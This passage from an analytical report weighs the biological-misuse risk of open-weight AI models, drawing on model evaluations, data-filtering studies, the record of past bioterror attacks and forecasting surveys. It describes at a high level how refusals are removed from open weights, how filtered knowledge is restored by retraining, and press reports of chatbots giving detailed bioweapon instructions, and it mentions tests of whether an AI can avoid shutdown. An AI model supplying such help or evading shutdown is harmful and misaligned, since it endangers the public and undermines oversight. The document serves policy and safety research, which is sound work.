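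The open and closed models scored almost the same on tacit knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives the gap as 1.2 percentage points in o3's favor and notes that DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. Wallace and colleagues report that their altered copy scored one point higher than o3. Their numbers differ slightly from those in the model card because they tested a nearly finished version of the model, while the card covers the released one. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points, so either figure is best read as a tie. The altered copy scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio ran four more tests and found the two about equal on average, though it judged o3 more reliable and more thorough overall.

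Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the tests, though the gap had been wider earlier in the testing. When SecureBio did its work, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available, and the altered copy generally beat it. Within weeks, before OpenAI had finished, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out and were competitive with the altered copy.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but gave the Chinese models neither, and they might have improved just as much. Outside reviewers sent OpenAI 22 recommendations about the testing, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. The test based on unpublished protocols was a response to one of the recommendations.

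The comparison with closed models was less demanding, because it used o3, which OpenAI's newest system had already overtaken. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known threats. By July 2025, it was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The near-tie with o3 therefore does not show that open models had caught up with the best closed ones.

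Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. They considered the marginal risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Once a model's weights are public, others can easily remove safeguards that the developer added after the main training. Many open models have few such safeguards to begin with. When Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to the same 13 models, ten of the models refused about 36% or fewer of the requests.

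The main protection that can remain after a developer releases a model's weights is to have left dangerous material out of the training data. The model then never learns that material, so an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and would have to train the model on what is missing.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they removed documents containing words associated with biological threats, in some cases only if a second program classified the document as being about the subject. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

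The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats, in which they could not compare the possible answers side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

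When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant passage, as a search tool might, it could still answer questions about dangerous material, a weakness that more careful filtering would not fix. O'Brien and colleagues note that in such cases the user could have found and read the passage without the model, so the model adds less. That is a fair reply when the obstacle is finding a document, but it is weaker when the user cannot understand the document, since chatbots are especially good at explaining difficult text.

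OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss-120b's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues, who discuss both results, suggest that the success of filtering depends on how developers do it, and that removing a whole field of knowledge works better than removing a narrow topic. Halving the data on a subject is also much milder than removing it, because a model trained on trillions of words may still learn a fact from the copies that remain.

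Filtering is far more durable than refusal training, but it is still cheap to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in the EleutherAI study would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

The two communities can disagree about what follows from what it takes to restore the filtered knowledge. Most novices lack the data and skill to do it themselves, and a person with both may need less help from a chatbot. But this protection depends on no capable person restoring the knowledge and publishing the model, because every novice could then download it, just as people already download models whose refusals others have removed.

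### Evo and other models of biological sequences

Developers of biological design tools have also filtered their training data, and Evo is an early example of how quickly others can build on a filtered model. Evo, a seven-billion-parameter model released in early 2024, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Its developers published the weights but, as a precaution, had left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

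Less than a month later, others had further trained Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted in March 2024. The center used the case to argue that a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

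The case is good evidence that the makers' choice did not restrict anyone else, but weaker evidence of danger. The new data covered only the shells of adeno-associated viruses, which are not known to cause disease. Researchers study these shells because gene therapies use them to carry genes into patients' cells. An openness advocate could cite the same case as an example of what open weights are for, since someone adapted a general model to a medical problem within weeks without needing permission.

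The developers of Evo 2, a much larger model, filtered its training data in the same way. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), an article on how to govern such models, reports that Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, and that leaving out viruses that infect human cells made it worse at predictions about them. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could restore part of the lost ability, though Evo 2 still performed much worse than a tool built for the task they tested.

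That result didn't show how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, answered the question for protein models by training matched pairs, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely intact. The loss grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger. It also varied greatly between virus families.

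Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most about $80 for the largest model. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 is more than ten times as large as that and would presumably cost more to restore. But the cost would have to rise enormously before it deterred a university laboratory, let alone a government.

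Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that other people can train a filtered model on the missing data, which is still on the public web. For this reason, some biosecurity researchers also want to restrict the most dangerous datasets. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out, which would reduce the skill needed.

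### Two conclusions from nearly equal scores

If an open model scores about the same as models people can already use, releasing it seems to add little risk. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss-120b, as did Reflection AI about Beam. Beam scored highest of 13 models on a test about human pathogens, but four others scored within about a point of it. Reflection AI also considered other tests, including a small trial with novices, and called Beam's marginal contribution to biological weapons "immaterial" compared with other open models.

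The opposite conclusion is that nearly equal scores mean the last point of control is gone, and that someone should have acted before the scores converged. On this view, a company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and ban users, but this protects the public only while its model can do something that open models cannot. Once an open model is as good, a banned user can download it instead.

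The two conclusions depend on different comparisons. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with a version of o3 that never refused, which in effect assumes that a determined attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards. Under that assumption, an open model with the same knowledge gives the attacker little extra help. If the safeguards hold, the fair comparison is with the o3 that the public could use, and an open model with the same score adds a great deal to what an attacker can do. Attacks on closed models succeed less often than they used to. As companies get better at protecting closed models, the marginal risk from an equally capable open model grows, even if neither model's test scores change.

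Comparing each release only with earlier open models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, but together they have raised the top score among open models by ten points. In the paper that supported OpenAI's own release, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

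## The record of biological attacks and what it says about how often misuse happens

A model's test scores don't measure how many people would try to use it for a biological attack, so both communities look to past attempts. There have been few, and researchers count them differently.

### How many attempts there have been

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) surveys every publicly reported case from the twentieth century, and a later revision extends the survey to the end of 2000. In 54 cases, someone alleged that a terrorist group was interested in biological agents, and Carus could substantiate 27. Eight of those groups acquired an agent, and five used one or tried to. The five included a British protest group that dumped contaminated soil outside a weapons laboratory and Kenyan rebels who poisoned cattle. Carus could confirm harm to people in only one case. Ordinary criminals used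 biological agents more often, in 16 confirmed cases.

START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, keeps the main database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks since 1990. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, counted 593 plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals up to 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those involved a biological agent, and most of the rest involved chemicals. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces and that can't spread from person to person.

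Most of the recent cases are small and involve ricin, a plant toxin. In one of the latest, a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing it, though so far this is only an accusation. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported the indictment in October.

Few of these attacks killed anyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a US risk assessment that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Among the terrorist incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, and the 24 crimes caused one death in total. They settled on a rate of about one incident a year, but other estimates range from one every three years to three or four a year. Some lists are much longer because they include hoaxes and threats, which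 made up 137 of Carus's 180 confirmed cases.

### Three attacks

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria that cause food poisoning. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The group wanted to make local residents too sick to vote in an upcoming election. Such a plan works best if people think the outbreak is natural, and no official account of the attack appeared until 1997.

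Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more money and wanted far more deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the AI policy institute GovAI, gives an estimate of about $60 million in today's money for the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction. The cult also recruited trained scientists and tried several times to spread biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it ever managed to make one. Sandbrink describes two possible reasons. The cult's lead biologist, a virologist with a PhD, seems to have misunderstood a basic fact about one agent, and he failed to make a published method work on another.

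In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial.

If the FBI was right, the deadliest of the three attacks was the work of a professional who already had the skill and the material. That fits Binder's wider finding that sophisticated biological cases are extremely uncommon and come from criminals with inside access, while violent non-state actors in general have little skill in biology or chemistry. Very few people have had both the skill and the desire to kill on a large scale. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could give the skill to people who already have the desire. If it did, the past failure rate would be a poor guide to the future one.

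### Why most attempts failed

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a weapons program's success depends more on skill and organization than on access to materials or written instructions. Her evidence includes government programs that struggled despite their advantages over terrorists. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons and Iraq about $80 million, and both had trouble coordinating large teams in secret. Secrecy makes it harder for scientists to pick up tacit knowledge from colleagues because it restricts who may talk to whom.

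In a civilian experiment in 2002, American scientists built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that anyone with the sequence could now do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, found that the work had depended on hands-on skill that the published paper did not convey.

Critics reply that this evidence is old. According to Righetti, many of the case studies come from the 1980s and 1990s, and since then suppliers have simplified the techniques and teachers have put courses and videos online. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that a person with fairly common laboratory skills could produce a known virus. AI models also do well on questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to outsiders, so some of this knowledge may never have been as hidden as the virologists believed. Sandbrink adds that AI agents could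 divide a large project into small tasks and direct laboratory robots. One person might then do the work of a team without having to trust or train anyone else, which would lower the organizational barrier as well as the skill barrier.

Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to recreate a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources.

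Neither position fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues very well. Very few of the novices finished, even with no need for secrecy, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but most learned to grow cells without a mentor. Her cases come mostly from governments that wanted weapons they could store and use in war. Someone trying to start an epidemic wouldn't need large quantities, because the disease would spread by itself. Laboratory robots are still mostly in institutions that would notice a stranger using them, so the argument from automation is largely a forecast as of 2026.

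Sandbrink points out that AI may also lead more people to attempt attacks if they come to believe it has made the work easy, whether or not it has. Past attacks may have been rare partly because would-be attackers were discouraged, since people who want to kill often choose whatever looks likely to work. Binder found 32 plots in which the plotters gave up on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons.

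### Which past events to count

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero, and that classic agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread beyond the people directly exposed. Alexander counts himself among AI safety advocates and is neutral on open weights, so this reading is not limited to openness advocates. Terrorism scholars often share it. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many predicted technological threats remain hypothetical.

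Millett and Snyder-Beattie include natural disease and attacks by governments. They counted 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which a state used or may have used biological weapons. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than 50 million. None of these events resembles an attack by a novice with a chatbot, since the governments had staff and budgets and nobody planned the influenza. But they show how much harm a disease can do once it spreads, which the failed terrorist attacks can't show.

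The choice matters so much because deaths from terrorism are very unevenly distributed. Earlier researchers had found that the toll of chemical and biological attacks roughly follows a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is about 1/√*x*. The chance of killing at least ten times as many people is therefore only about three times lower.

On this curve the median attack kills four people, but the average depends on the highest possible death toll. If that limit is *M*, the average is about 2√*M*. That is about 60 deaths per attack with a limit of 1,000, about 2,000 with a limit of one million, and about 140,000 with a limit of five billion. Two people can agree on every recorded attack and still estimate averages thousands of times apart, because they disagree about how many people an unprecedented attack could kill.

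The curve is a weak basis for estimating the largest attacks. It includes chemical attacks, and it extends a pattern from attacks with at most a few thousand casualties to attacks a million times larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also applied it to one attack a year, although it covers only attacks that killed at least one person, and only one of the 42 terrorist incidents on their list did. Counting only deadly attacks would cut their yearly figure about fortyfold. Still, past attacks don't justify a low limit on the death toll, since no terrorist has ever released a germ capable of causing a pandemic. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who observed that people take the largest thing they have seen for the largest there is.

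Estimates of how many people would attempt such an attack also depend on which past plots are used for comparison. Righetti looked for past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one. A colleague's database suggested about two people with science or engineering degrees in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 attempts a year per million such people. Righetti also considered known plots by Americans to assassinate US presidents. Their rate was about 0.1 per million people a year, ten times higher, and no data show which rate is the better guide.

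Public records also miss attempts. START relies entirely on public sources and knows the educational background of fewer than a third of the individuals in its database. Righetti counted about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year set out to use it. Officials found an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, only because of a building code violation. Openness advocates could find some reassurance in a large number of hidden attempts, because even more people would have tried and failed, but it would also mean that more people would use an effective tool if they got one.

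### What fifty years without an epidemic can prove

No non-state group is publicly known to have started an epidemic. Suppose that this has been true for 50 years and that the chance of such an attack was the same every year. If that yearly chance is *p*, the probability of 50 years without an attack is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Statisticians look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of no attacks, which here is about 5.8%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event, gives 6%.

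So the record rules out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance of such an attack above about 6%, but it is also consistent with much lower chances. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, 50 years without an attack would happen about 95% of the time, and at 1%, about 60% of the time.

Most of the disagreement between the two communities is about whether the yearly chance of an attack is closer to 0.1% or 6%. The chance of at least one attack in the next ten years is about 1% at the lower rate and close to 50% at the higher. If each attack killed a million people, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year at the lower rate and 60,000 at the higher.

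The calculation also assumes that the chance never changes, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who believes AI has changed the risk should count only the years since capable models became available. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, so the record covers about two years with an open model of that strength. Two years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above 78%.

This is why the debate turns to expert judgment, including Righetti's own estimate of how much an AI laboratory coach would raise the odds.

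### Misuse since capable open models appeared

By late 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI model, open or closed, had helped anyone carry out a biological attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published that October by researchers at Harvard including Stephen Casper, treats the first major attack as something still to come. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and ask which decisions led to it. Casper and his coauthors examined mistakes that developers, distributors and governments might make, and ended with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. They also note that leading developers, in their model reports, and the government bodies that test models in Britain and the United States now consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI a credible concern. That judgment about what could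 happen rests largely on tests like those in the previous section.

There is better evidence that people have asked chatbots about biological weapons. In the summer of 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users around the world had put such questions to ChatGPT and other chatbots. In several cases the chatbots answered with detailed instructions, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation. *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, adds that the users' accounts were blocked but that the authorities never learned of them. These users are few among more than a billion, and asking a question doesn't mean someone is planning an attack. Some were probably curious or testing the chatbot. But the total exceeds the number of biological cases of every kind that START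 recorded in 35 years, so even a small share of serious inquiries would matter.

Reports from AI companies need careful reading, because an attempt that a company spots in its logs may be anything from a few alarming questions to a working laboratory. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) summarizes a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September. Despite the title, Elgan writes of "attempts to develop biological weapons" and begins with people in Yemen who used Claude to work on missiles.

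Terrorists' known uses of AI have been more ordinary than biological attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, with effects that build gradually. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by ICCT, a counter-terrorism center in The Hague, opens with the case of a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. The police account does not mention a biological agent.

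Nearly all of this evidence concerns closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse and report it. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators would have to seize the machine to learn what that person had asked. The lack of reported biological plots involving open models is therefore much weaker evidence that misuse is rare than a similar lack would be for ChatGPT.

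### Reassurance or a lagging sign

The attack statistics are more reassuring when set against the growth in access to biology. Since 2000 the internet has put vast amounts of biological information within anyone's reach, and making DNA to order has become routine. If missing information had been the main thing holding attackers back, attacks should have become more common. Instead, Binder found that ideologically motivated events with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material have generally declined since about 2000, and that the last year with more than ten was 2017. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) likewise describes two decades in which terrorists experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people, although the US government had feared much worse.

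But another explanation for the trend is that the totals rose and fell with a few organizations. The peaks in Binder's figures come from Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017, and those groups mostly used chemicals. The next such organization would have access to AI from the start. The title of the West Point article also mentions "the possibility of a dystopian future".

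Others regard the absence of attacks as a lagging sign that changes only after the danger has grown. A plotter needs time to find the tools, learn the work and fail a few times, and the public often hears of a plot only when it reaches court. Deadly biological terrorism has also been so rare that an increase could easily go unseen. The 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014 included one deadly attack, a rate of about one every 42 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in two years is 95%. If AI had tripled the rate, the chance would still be 87%, and if AI had increased it tenfold, 62%.

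No deadly biological attack has occurred in the two years since DeepSeek R1 was released, which is slightly reassuring. Two such years are about one and a half times as likely if the rate of attacks has not changed as if it has risen tenfold. They are strong evidence only against a much larger increase. If AI had made deadly attacks a hundred times as frequent, the chance of two years without one would be about 1%.

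Alexander still expects a warning, because AI should make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. He concedes that the strongest objection is the speed of AI progress. Attempts are so rare that there may be none in the short time between AI doubling the effectiveness of attacks and increasing it a thousandfold. But he thinks AI will probably also increase the number of attempts. Failed plots would then be the earliest evidence, and Binder argues that they may be better evidence of terrorists' abilities than successful attacks are. But police forces don't have to publish the plots they stop, and the companies that blocked the accounts in the *Journal*'s investigation had not told the police.

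## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers cannot tell from the record of attacks whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or several percent, so they have asked people to estimate it. Some respondents are specialists, and others are superforecasters, who have predicted political and other world events unusually well in tournaments but may not know any biology.

### The 2025 forecasts

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. It recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Among the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity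 and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

Experts and superforecasters each estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what chatbots could do. The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. Under the assumption that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. Some of the other assumptions raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

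The institute also asked about more direct help, with AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In that case, the median expert put the chance at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when respondents assumed that developers would keep the leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals, and that major economies would require nucleic acid synthesis screening. By those medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

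Biosecurity researchers can cite this result in favor of keeping models closed, but the support is limited because the institute treated closed weights and jailbreak protection as one safeguard, and the 0.4% also assumes screening. An openness advocate could attribute most of the reduction to screening without contradicting any of these numbers. The scenario is also becoming harder to achieve, because open-weight models that outscore most virologists on the virology test are already available.

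### Whether models have reached the level the experts named

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models have improved since. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that models now outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

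The 1.5% forecast was for the case where models reached this level by early 2026, which they did. Someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% in that case must have put the chance of it happening at 20% or less, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. To be consistent with their own numbers, they should now say 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey for the same institute of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey asked about the laboratory trial with novices that Hong and colleagues were running, and about the chance of an outbreak in 2028, broadly defined as an accident or attack that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate for the outbreak was again 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the test months before the survey.

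The two panels were not the same people, and the second may not have been thinking about that test. Still, the second panel gave the lower number even though it expected chatbots to help novices a great deal. A forecast of what people would believe if something happened seems to be an unreliable predictor of what a similar group believes once it has happened.

The trial suggests an error in the 1.5% estimate. The first panel had treated AI passing a written test as about as dangerous as half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. But few of Hong's novices finished the central tasks with models of the generation that had passed the test, and none of those tasks involved influenza. So AI has passed the written test, but nobody has shown that it has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, or come close to doing so.

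After the trial, Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 respondents again, and 65 replied. On the outbreak question, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel's median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a similar assumption.

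The respondents did not expect to see such results soon. Their median forecast for novices with chatbots was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on tests, so these forecasts could be too low. However, these respondents had just overestimated what chatbots would do in a laboratory.

### How far apart the respondents were

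When Parry and colleagues asked their panel about the 2028 outbreak, a quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. Openness advocates and biosecurity researchers could each find a sizeable group of respondents who agreed with them.

Individuals are also very unsure of their own numbers. Righetti estimated the narrower risk of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out an attack without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies by the share of attempts that would become epidemics and the number of people who would die. In the model, most of the increase in risk from AI comes from about 20 million people with science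 or engineering degrees. Righetti assumed that AI would raise the share of them who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%, and would double the share who try.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed this work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year without AI help, and the typical reviewer's 90% range ran from 0.01% to 1%. With AI that could coach both the laboratory work and the planning, the median rose to 0.6% and the range rose to 0.1% to 3.3%, which still overlaps the first range.

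| Survey | Event | Median yearly chance | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if models match the best virology team |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.7% if chatbots raise novices' success from 5% to 25% |
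| Righetti's reviewers | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.1% | 0.6% if AI coaches laboratory work and planning |

Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural diseases, for which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 0.85%. But the institute had recruited some of those experts for their interest in existential risk. Across all subjects, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives catastrophic risks a lot of attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference between the two groups' estimates mostly disappeared in the 2025 survey, which recruited from laboratories as well as think tanks.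 Recruitment may be the reason, although the 2025 question also concerned a much less extreme event.

Knowing more biology did not help people predict the trial. Virologists expected 30% of novices to finish without chatbots and 40% with them. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the true rates. With only 17 virologists, the comparison is noisy, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Accuracy on the trial also made little difference to estimates of outbreak risk, as the 15 people who forecast the trial best had put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, not far below everyone else.

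### Searching for the questions that divide people

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for facts that might explain disagreements about AI risk in general through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes the exercise, which involved 22 people for part of the spring of 2023. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

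The sceptics and the worried group both looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between the groups. Neither side moved much toward the other during the study. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, including harm short of extinction.

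A figure as low as 5% is less surprising than it may seem, because people's forecasts already allow for what they expect to learn. If a sceptic and a worried expert agree on how likely each answer to a question is, then on average learning the answer leaves the gap between them unchanged. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only when the two sides predict different answers, so that the result surprises one of them more. The laboratory trial did not meet that condition for the panel that forecast it, because superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists had all expected chatbots to help.

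Only part of this carries over to biology. The 2023 participants were arguing about whether humanity would end or lose control over its future by 2100, and much of that depends on what AI systems might do on their own. Biological misuse involves a human attacker and a series of steps that researchers can test one at a time, and the concern is about the next few years. An openness advocate and a biosecurity researcher could, in principle, agree today on a trial that would be informative by 2028. But even with carefully chosen questions, weeks of good-faith argument may still leave people about where they started.

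### What a forecast of a rare event is worth

Nobody can score these forecasts in any useful time. If 2028 passed without the forecast event, that would hardly show which panelists were right, because such a year is almost as likely at a yearly risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%. It would take about 250 such years to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon settled, and whether their skill extends to questions like these is unknown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) leaves open whether superforecasters can judge how much a model's abilities would help with a given step of a cyberattack, and such judgments are no easier in biology.

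Older forecasts are hard to score even in hindsight. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out chemical attacks in 2007. The experts' estimate was reasonable if any such attack counts, but too pessimistic if they had something like a destroyed city in mind.

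Another problem is anchoring, the tendency of people who see a number before giving their own to stay near it. The reviewers who came close to Righetti's estimates had just read the report that contained them. Parry's respondents gave much more similar answers in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result. Either the new evidence or a wish to conform would have brought their answers closer together, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

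AI forecasters are now very good, but they do not yet overcome the limits of forecasting on this question. A model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026. That September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of predictions from four leading models, covering subjects that include human-caused epidemics. The models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while the institute's human experts had estimated 2%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, among those AI forecasters still have to prove they can answer. "How much would releasing these weights raise the risk?" is a conditional question.

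Comparisons between one person's estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. Someone who overestimates every risk fourfold will still get the ratio between the risk with safeguards and the risk without them right. This is a reason to take the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% somewhat more seriously than either figure alone, although both are guesses by the same person.

For the dispute over open weights, the most serious gap in these surveys is that neither set out to recruit people who build, publish or defend open models. The 2025 survey recruited through biology departments and biosecurity circles, and the later one asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. A few such people may have taken part by chance, but no one can use these surveys to compare the two communities' forecasts. If openness advocates believe the yearly risk is 0.005%, a quarter of Parry's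 panel agrees with them. If they would say 0.3%, like the median respondent, then they disagree with biosecurity researchers about something other than how often misuse will happen.

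## Responses to the 2024 US consultation on open model weights

Neither forecasting survey set out to recruit openness advocates, but in early 2024 the US government asked them and biosecurity researchers the same written questions. Both groups had the same month to reply and could cite the same two small experiments, which RAND and OpenAI had published that January. Their replies make it easy to compare how the two groups read the same evidence.

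### What the government asked

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of open model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work. It published its questions on 26 February 2024, accepted comments until 27 March and received 332.

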